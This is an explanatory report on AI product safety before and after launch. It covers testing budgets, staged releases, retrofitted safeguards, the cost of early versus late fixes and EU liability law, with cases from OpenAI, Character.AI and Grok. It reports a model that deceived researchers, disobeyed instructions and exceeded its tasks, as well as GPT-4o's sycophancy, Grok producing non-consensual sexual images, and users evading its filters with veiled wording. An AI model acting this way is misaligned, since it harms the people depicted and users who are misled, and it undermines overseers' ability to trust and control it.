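Developers of the models face much stronger competition. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

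In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days for tests that had previously taken months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to more efficient testing, including automation, and said it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

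These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and neither shows that a short test missed a particular danger. OpenAI's reply is plausible for existing tests, since software can run a fixed set of queries in an hour. But automation helps much less with finding dangers that nobody has written a test for, and the GPT-4 tester's remark suggests that finding them can take months.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Later that month, OpenAI paused some of its other model work, days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could be expensive.

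OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets the precautions for each level of risk. Reaching this level triggered stronger safeguards, and OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Like a row in the airline's table, the policy links a result to an action chosen beforehand. But OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were sufficient.

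At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but acting without permission does the most damage in that kind of work.

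This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch even at a company under heavy commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about how reliably they do so. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

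Companies can also withdraw conditions they have set for themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if they became too capable for it to control, then rolled back that commitment in February 2026. An airline can change its launch conditions just as easily unless someone outside the product team has to approve the change.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, which is another reason for the airline to retest with new queries. Baronchelli's comments suggest also testing whether the agent accurately reports what it did, including anything it couldn't complete, so the airline should compare "Your refund is on its way" with the payment record.

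### The case for learning from real use

Adams had a point when he said a chatbot needs real-world experience. Testers can't anticipate everything people will ask, and no test within the airline's budget is large enough to reveal rare faults. The airline would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one query in 10,000. That is 15 times its testing budget, but live traffic would reach that number in a month.

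Testing with real users also reveals faults in how people interact with the product. The British team learned from its pilots that people put too much trust in answers with the GOV.UK name on them and phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't handle. An expert grading prepared queries would probably have missed both problems. The team made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

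Delaying the launch can also harm people. If staff give wrong answers to 5% of refund queries and the assistant would get 3% wrong, the delay leads to 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 queries. Passengers also wait longer for a reply. A company that expects its assistant to be perfect may keep a worse service running for months.

Many early errors are cheap to correct. In a month-long stage with 3,000 queries and a 3% error rate, the assistant would give about 90 wrong answers, costing roughly $3,240. If the airline keeps records, it can find those passengers, correct the answers and pay what it owes. It may learn more from this than from another 2,000 prepared queries. A supplier can also often reverse a bad model update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

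This argument strongly supports a limited release of a product that has already passed its tests, but it is much weaker for MyCity, because experience improves a product only if someone looks for errors and acts on them. The city had months of real questions before journalists discovered the unlawful advice, and the later audit found that the chatbot was still unreliable.

The airline can also test the assistant on live queries without showing passengers its answers. Staff reply as usual while the assistant produces its own answers in the background, and the team compares the two. The team can find unexpected questions and rare mistakes this way at little risk. The comparison doesn't show whether passengers will misunderstand an answer or trust it too much, so the airline will still need a stage in which passengers see the assistant's answers.

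### Harms that cannot be undone

The case for early release depends on being able to repair the damage, but some damage is permanent. A passenger who skips a dose of insulin on the assistant's advice may die. If a landlord unlawfully turns a tenant away, the tenant will probably have had to find another home by the time the city corrects its chatbot.

Even an ordinary refund error can be hard to reverse. A passenger who is wrongly told that a delay doesn't qualify for a refund may never complain, so the airline should check a sample of refusals as well as the complaints to find such errors.

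A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it doesn't make each injury less severe, and it may not reveal the fault. If the assistant gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 queries, a stage with 3,000 queries has only a 3% chance of showing it. Most likely, the airline would see no dangerous answers during the month-long stage and open the assistant to everyone, after which it would give one about once every 100 days. If the airline waited for use to reveal the fault before adding a safeguard, the safeguard would come after the injury it is supposed to prevent.

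The airline has to address such hazards before launch. It can block medical questions, pass them to trained staff, and test the filter on hundreds of medical queries, even though the hazard came last in the original ranking. Live monitoring is still a worthwhile extra safeguard, but the launch decision shouldn't depend on it.

A developer can't undo the release of a model whose weights anyone can download. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying one such model, saying that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", The Hans India reported in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A developer can first offer such a model through its own servers, where it can still restrict or withdraw access. After publishing the weights, it can release a safer version but can't make anyone stop using the old one.

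## Adding safeguards to a product already in use

Most products run on their maker's servers, so the company can change them after launch. A repair has up to six steps: noticing the failure, containing it, patching it, retraining the model if patches aren't enough, rerunning the regression tests, and telling users. A regression test is a fixed set of queries that a team reruns after every change to check whether the change broke anything. How quickly a team can take these steps depends largely on what it built before launch.

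### What to build before launch

The airline needs logs that record each query, the answer, the pages the assistant retrieved, and the version of each component that produced it. Without them, it can't work out what went wrong or which passengers to contact. Logs also hold personal details, so the airline should decide in advance who may read them and when to delete them.

Version control keeps every earlier state of the prompt, the refund pages, the filters and the code. The airline should save these as a set, along with the name of the model that ran with them. If it goes back to last month's model but keeps this week's prompt, it will be running a combination nobody has tested.

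An off switch lets staff disable the whole assistant, or one tool such as refunds, without releasing new software. The switch has to sit outside the model, because a faulty model may ignore an instruction to stop issuing refunds. Customers also need another way to get help while the assistant is off. If it handles 1,000 queries a day and staff need six minutes for each, switching it off adds 100 hours of staff work a day.

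The regression tests can start as a copy of the launch tests and grow by one query for every fault found later. Finally, someone needs the authority to use these tools. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety staff at the social network X who had concerns about the chatbot Grok found it hard to tell which team to contact at xAI, which makes Grok. The airline can name a person with this authority for each shift, and it can rehearse a return to the old version before launch and time it.

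### Noticing the failure

If experts read a random share *s* of the live answers, the first faulty answer they read will be, on average, the 1/*s*-th faulty answer sent. With 50 answers read out of 1,000 a day, *s* is 0.05, so about 20 passengers will have received a faulty answer by the time an expert sees one. That number is the same for common and rare faults, but a fault in one query in ten reaches 20 passengers within five hours, while a fault in one query in 1,000 takes about 20 days. The airline can catch harmful faults sooner by reading a larger share of the answers that could do the most damage, such as refusals of large claims.

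Usage can stay high while a product does harm, so an alert that fires only when usage falls can miss the problem. In early January 2026, Grok was filling X with sexualised images of real people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that X's head of product announced that four days of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history.

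### Containing the fault, then patching it

The airline should contain a fault before looking for its cause. Suppose a new model version makes the assistant give 40 passengers a day the wrong deadline. If the team spends three days diagnosing the fault first, 120 passengers get the wrong deadline. If it restores the old version within an hour and investigates afterwards, about two do.

The times in this table are rough estimates that leave out testing.

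| Measure | How fast it works | Which failures it can reach | What it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | Minutes, if there is a switch | Any fault confined to that feature | Everything useful the feature did |
| Return to the old version | Minutes to a day | Faults that arrived with an update | The update's improvements, and facts that have changed since |
| Restrict access | Hours | Faults that only some users cause or suffer | Service for the people it shuts out |
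| Change the system prompt | Minutes | Tone, scope and known wrong answers, if the model obeys | Right answers to other queries |
| Add or tighten a filter | Minutes to weeks | Faults with a recognisable pattern | Harmless queries that resemble the bad ones |
| Add an age check | Weeks | Harm to children in particular | Access for adults it mistakes for children |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Behaviour that appears in many wordings and on every route into the product | Potentially any other behaviour |

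Restoring an old version can bring back outdated facts. If the airline extended its refund window from 30 days to 45 last week, restoring last month's version of everything would make the assistant say 30 again. The team should restore the old model, prompt and filters but keep the current refund page, and test that combination in the rehearsal.

Teams retrain the model last because retraining is slow and requires them to retest the whole product. An airline that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it. The airline can switch to another model, but this also changes how the assistant answers every query.

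### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

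Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but results on fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. A hazard analysis should expose a written requirement that has no test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it wanted.

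OpenAI launched the update because of users' reactions and later called that decision "the wrong call". Users' approval is weak evidence that a model isn't flattering them, because people often enjoy flattery. But the testers' doubts were vague, and a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off might never release one. OpenAI could have checked those doubts with a quick test, such as giving the old and new versions a few dozen messages in which someone describes a reckless plan and counting how often each version encouraged it.

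The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The prompt change came about three days after the release began, and the previous version was fully restored after about five.

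Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, pointed to changes that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday as a fix, so a difference between the two doesn't by itself show what caused the problem. OpenAI's explanation focuses on training.

The rollback removed the update, including any improvements. It couldn't make GPT-4o less flattering than it had been in early April, and OpenAI's two accounts include no measurements of sycophancy from before or after.

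OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch approval process, and to let behaviour such as deception or hallucination block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, reportedly over deceptive behaviour, is consistent with that promise, but doesn't show how the company would handle a subtler fault that users like.

### Why patches interact

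The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

During this kind of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers with a high combined score. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the honest answer leads by

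(0.8 + 0.4*w*) − (0.5 + 0.9*w*) = 0.3 − 0.5*w*

Two changes can each pass a test on their own but fail together. In an invented example, the honest answer leads the flattering one by 0.1 when the weight is 0.4. Raising the weight to 0.55 cuts the lead to 0.025, so that change alone would pass a test. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.7 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

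Patches outside the model also interact. Suppose the airline's assistant has been inventing discounts, so the airline adds a filter that blocks any answer containing a price. Passengers then complain that the assistant doesn't say how much their refund will be, so someone adds an instruction to always state the amount. The model follows the instruction, and the filter blocks its correct answers. Ten patches form 45 pairs, far too many to test separately after every change. Instead, the airline can test the complete product each time and remove patches it no longer needs.

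A new instruction in the system prompt also affects queries that had no problem. Instructions to abstain, for example, made two older models decline a tenth of the queries they could have answered. Added code can do more damage. ToolGuard halved the number of permitted changes that GPT 5.4 completed. Retraining can unintentionally undo safety work, as fine-tuning on school mathematics did in the experiment by Maini and colleagues.

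### Rerunning the tests and telling users

An average score can hide answers that a patch has made worse. Suppose the airline reruns 400 queries after a patch and finds that 30 wrong answers are now right, but 15 right answers are now wrong. Accuracy has risen by almost 4 percentage points, but the 15 new failures might include answers about the rule that passengers ask about most.

Some of those failures will be due to chance. If two runs of an unchanged assistant give different results on 6% of queries, as in the example of the testing budget, about 24 of the 400 results would change without any patch, roughly 12 from pass to fail and 12 from fail to pass. The team can find out which failures the patch caused by running each of the 15 queries five more times on both the old version and the new one, which takes only 150 runs. A query that passes every time on the old version and fails every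 time on the new one has almost certainly got worse.

Users need to know about both the original fault and the repair. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to explain even small updates and list their known limitations. The airline should post a general notice, but a passenger who gave up on a valid claim because of a wrong answer probably won't read it, so the airline should also search its logs and write to that passenger directly.

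### Character.AI's protections for minors

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, which anyone can create. In October 2024, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. It did so the same day that the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide, sued the company, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Character.AI also released a separate version for teenagers that year.

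A year later, the company decided that these protections weren't enough. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, the company called this the right thing to do, given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should interact with the technology.

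What Character.AI knew before it opened the service to teenagers is less clear than what OpenAI knew before its update. About 13 months passed between the first safeguards and the ban. In that time, the company went from restricting what its characters could say to removing the feature for one group of users, a measure that ranks much higher in the Department of Defense's order of safeguards.

A filter for sexual content was probably the wrong measure for part of the problem, because it checks individual messages, and an unhealthy attachment can grow over weeks in which every message looks harmless. A time limit addresses this more directly, though two hours a day is still a lot of conversation. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that teenagers kept some features after the ban, including making images with safety limits and rereading their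 old chats.

The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) describes a model that estimates a user's age from their interactions and other data. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combines this model with outside tools such as Persona, which verifies identities.

Any model that estimates whether users are minors makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are minors, and its model flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It flags 9,000 minors and misses 1,000. It also flags 4,500 adults, who make up a third of everyone it flags. An identity check lets those adults back in, but it does nothing to find the 1,000 missed minors, who can still use the feature.

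eSafety, the Australian regulator, tells parents in its guide to the service that under-18s have had no open-ended chat since 25 November 2025. There is little public evidence of how many have got past the age checks since then, so it is hard to judge how well the ban has held. An abrupt ban can also upset teenagers who have become attached to a character. A company avoids that difficulty if it never offers them the feature.

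### Grok's image editing

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photo. Safety teams at X had already warned management repeatedly that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, Siddiqui and colleagues reported. A worker who labelled images said that Grok had been getting requests to "undress" people since the spring and estimated that it complied about 90% of the time. Users had also complained publicly, and one post in June drew more than 27 million views.

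These accounts come largely from anonymous former employees, and xAI didn't respond to the reporters' detailed questions. Siddiqui and colleagues also describe a technical weakness that outsiders could have predicted. X normally found child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, but an image that Grok has just created isn't in any database. An anonymous source also told KEYT that, shortly before the scandal, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator.

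On 31 December, Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 for each day of delay. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and estimated a total of about 23,000 over 11 days. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

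On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which reduced the number of images but left the ability in place for anyone willing to pay. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also blocked users from generating such images with Grok on X in countries where they are illegal, DW reported. The two limits came eight and 14 days after the surge began, but about seven months after the complaint that millions of people had seen.

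Several groups then checked whether the restrictions worked. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) compared images that Grok posted publicly on X before and after the first limit. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results. Months later, Wired investigated again, and Social Media Today summarised its findings.

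| Date in 2026 | Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Grok's public posts on X | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half |
| 14–16 January | Reuters | Requests to the chatbot | Sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| 27–28 January | Reuters | Requests to the chatbot | Sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts |
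| June | Wired | Images made with Grok | Users could still generate sexualised deepfakes |

The results differ mainly because the restrictions covered some ways of using Grok but not others. Judging by the public posts alone, the repair had largely worked, but AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, including full nudity. The fall from 45 of 55 to 29 of 43 is too small to show an improvement, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so stronger safeguards were clearly possible.

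Narrow rules also left gaps on X itself. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. By June, users were getting around the limits with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The airline could make both mistakes if it filtered invented discounts out of its website chat but not its app, and if the filter looked only for the word "discount" and missed "money off".

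InternetUA also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view that xAI might have broken the law by not building in proper protections from the start, and had seen no evidence yet that the new limits worked. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, with no finding on whether X had met its duties on illegal content. The European Commission had been investigating X since January. Vergnolle (2026) wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although Grok was part of the platform.

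On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies can't put an image generator on the EU market unless it has adequate safeguards against this, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. They can therefore no longer launch one there first and add these safeguards later.

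### When a retrofit is the right tool

Some dangers appear only after launch. If an airline changes its refund window, its assistant's old answer becomes wrong, and someone has to edit the page the assistant draws on. Attackers also invent new methods, and updating a classifier to catch them is much faster than retraining a model.

People may also use a product in ways its makers didn't plan for. OpenAI says it saw much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year before the GPT-4o update, and that such use wasn't a main focus of its safety work at the time. An agreeable answer does much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone choosing a title for a poem. A company can reasonably learn of this kind of change from how people use the product, as long as it is watching for it.

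Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed, and repairing them quickly helps. During its investigation, Ofcom found that X's age gates let unverified accounts see pornography under specific conditions. The fault had little to do with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

Companies can also call a danger unforeseen when it wasn't. Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, and said xAI would fix such bugs immediately. But AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. Safety staff had described this danger in advance, so by waiting to fix it, xAI left a known hazard in the product until it hurt people.

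### When a retrofit comes too late

A safeguard added after release can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices the fault. Even a perfect filter added on 8 January would not have helped the women whose altered photos were already on X. Many of them hadn't used Grok. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people's posts. Telling users about a fault is therefore not enough when the victims are the people in the photos.

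Retrofitting is also difficult when a feature is dangerous for the same reason it is attractive. One of Grok's companion characters was instructed to expect the user's undivided adoration and to be extremely jealous, according to source code that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained. A filter could block its worst sentences, but the character would still be designed to make people feel that they shouldn't leave. To change that, the company would have to redesign or withdraw the character, and either would probably reduce the use that the instructions were meant to produce.

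Finally, a company can't recall copies that have left its servers. People can save images, and search engines can archive AI chats, a risk the World Economic Forum article mentions. X works with StopNCII.org, a service that turns an intimate image into a digital fingerprint. Platforms that check for this fingerprint can block the image, but they can't delete a copy saved on someone's phone.

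## What early and late safety work costs, and who pays

Advocates of early safety work often say that a fault can cost 100 times as much to fix late as early. That figure comes from software of the 1970s and covers only what a company spends on the repair. It leaves out harm to users, which the company may never have to pay for.

### Where the 100-fold figure comes from

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, first reported the effect in 1976. His 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and showed a much smaller increase for small projects. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every later citation of the effect to that book or to related work. They also checked nine sources that a report on NASA projects had listed as studies of the effect. By their count, only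 Boehm's book used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the effect on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged when each fault entered the project and when they removed it. The researchers estimated the time per fault by dividing the length of each review or test by the number of faults it removed. The table gives the median time per fault in minutes.

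| When the fault arose | Earliest check recorded | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Faults in the requirements took about twice as long to fix in the later tests, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in a unit test.

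This is good evidence against a 100-fold increase during development, but much weaker evidence against a doubling, because the researchers deliberately ignored small differences. The projects were also unusual, since half had teams of six or fewer and all used a method with careful early reviews, developed at the institute that employed two of the researchers. The teams removed 44% of their faults before coding began, so the results don't show what happens when a team skips early checks.

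The data also stop at delivery, when a retrofit begins. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that on large projects, fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones. Menzies and colleagues could not check these figures because the raw data were never available.

For AI products, the work needed for a late fix seems to depend heavily on the layer being fixed. Changing a refund page takes minutes, while filtering pretraining data requires a new training run. Some changes to training data can also be made late, as Tice and colleagues showed by adding theirs in the last 1% of training. These examples don't track the same faults from design into live use, so they can't provide an AI equivalent of Boehm's figures.

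Even if a fault takes no longer to fix after launch, the losses from it grow until it is fixed. Suppose an old refund page causes 30 wrong answers a day, costing $36 each on average. Correcting the page takes ten minutes whether it is done before launch or three weeks after, but by the later date the wrong answers have cost $22,680.

### A simple comparison

A company can compare the two approaches by estimating five quantities. Early work pays when

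*C* + *D* < *p*(*L* + *R*)

where *C* is the cost of the work, *D* is the cost of the delay, *p* is the chance of the failure without the work, *L* is the loss if it happens and *R* is the cost of the repair.

Suppose the airline can spend $200,000 on preventing a serious failure, and the delay would cost another $150,000. The failure would cause $1.5 million in losses and cost $300,000 to repair.

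| Situation | Early work and delay | Expected cost that the airline avoids | Cheaper for the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of failure | $350,000 | $360,000 | Early work |
| 10% chance of failure | $350,000 | $180,000 | Launch now |
| 20% chance, but outsiders bear half of *L* | $350,000 | $210,000 | Launch now |
| 20% chance, but the work prevents only three-quarters of failures | $350,000 | $270,000 | Launch now |

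The break-even probability is about 19%. A team that can't tell a 15% risk from a 25% risk can't use this formula to decide, but working through it will show which estimate the team most needs to improve.

In the third row, passengers or other outsiders suffer half the loss and can't recover it. The airline saves $140,000 by launching now, while the outsiders' expected loss is $150,000. Launching now is therefore slightly worse overall but much better for the airline. The women whose photos Grok altered were in the same position as these outsiders.

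The fourth row corrects the formula's least realistic assumption, that early work always succeeds. If the work reduces the chance of failure from *p* to *q*, the right-hand side becomes (*p* − *q*)(*L* + *R*). In this example, the work has to prevent at least 97% of failures to be worth its cost, and few safeguards are that effective.

But the airline could do only part of the work. Suppose $40,000 of it, such as a cap on refunds, causes no delay and halves the chance of failure to 10%. That part saves an expected $180,000 and is clearly worth doing. The remaining work and the delay would cost $310,000 and save at most another $180,000. If a team presents its safety work as a single package, the company may reject the cheap parts along with the expensive ones.

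The formula also leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- A small company can't lose more than it has. If a start-up with $500,000 in assets faces a $1.5 million loss, bankruptcy passes most of that loss to other people.
- A staged release can reduce *L* without the full delay, because fewer people meet the fault.
- Logs and an off switch built before launch make later repairs cheaper, including repairs of faults that nobody predicted.
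- An average treats a death as a large sum of money, so the formula can't replace a separate limit on irreversible harm.

### What a delay costs

The airline can estimate part of *D* from its own figures. At the earlier figures of $4 saved per right answer and $36 lost per wrong one, an assistant that gets 88% of 1,000 daily queries right and 3% wrong saves a net $2,440 a day. A delay cost of $150,000 is then about two months of lost savings.

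The cost of losing customers to a rival is harder to estimate. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Hendricks and Singhal found that companies lost about 5% of their market value on average when they announced that a product would be late. Some of that fall may reflect investors' suspicion that the company has other problems, rather than the delay itself.

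Being first is also a less reliable advantage than managers may assume. Golder and Tellis examined 50 product categories for *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. Long-term market leaders had often entered years later. Neither study covers AI, and both predate products that can reach millions of people in a week.

The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Deadline pressure reportedly shortened OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o, but competition didn't stop the company from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that sells to businesses may also lose more customers from a public failure than from a month's delay, in which case competition increases *L* as well as *D*.

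### Product liability in the European Union

Liability law can make a company pay for losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

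Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the text that treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers and exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

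The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If the airline's assistant harmed a passenger because of a defect in the rented model, the passenger could claim from both the airline and the supplier.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable under the directive for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A passenger who skips insulin on the assistant's advice might therefore have a claim under the directive, while one who misses a refund would have to rely on other law, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

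A company could contest even the medical claim. The directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so the company could argue that a dangerous answer is only information. The passenger could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer. Courts will probably have to decide where the boundary falls.

The rule on software updates in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) matters most for retrofits. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that leaves a known hazard in a live chatbot therefore can't rely on the chatbot having been safe at launch, and a careless repair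 can also make the company liable.

A large update may count as a new product, so an assistant launched in November 2026 could come under the new rules after a substantial modification in 2027. It isn't yet clear how much a model has to change for this to happen. Under the directive, a better later version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, which gives some protection to companies that improve their products.

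Courts can also help passengers prove their claims by ordering a company to disclose relevant evidence and presuming that the product was defective if the company refuses. This makes poor record-keeping riskier, since a company without test results will struggle to rebut the presumption.

In the airline example, early work would again be slightly cheaper if the airline were fully liable for the outsiders' losses, but only if the injured people recovered more than about 93% of their money. If they recovered half, the airline's expected cost would be $285,000, still less than the $350,000 for early work. Legal fees and damage to the company's reputation would lower the 93% threshold.

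The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back, and that even the centrist allies of the Commission's president are divided.

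### The AI Act's later deadlines

Liability applies after harm, while the EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems beforehand. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives this timetable, as updated on 21 October 2026:

| Date | What applies |
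|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, with enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions added by the amendment |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery |

One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, a company could spend heavily on early safety work and then find it had met the wrong specification.

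Banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). But the legal scholar Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and argued that the EU had gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands.

The delay lowers the immediate cost of launching a tool to screen job applicants without the required safety work, and it may also reward an early launch. As first adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to systems already on the market only if their design later changed significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, a company that launches in 2027 could avoid duties that would bind a rival launching in 2028. The airline's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so the delay makes little difference to it. The airline already has to tell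 passengers that they are dealing with AI.

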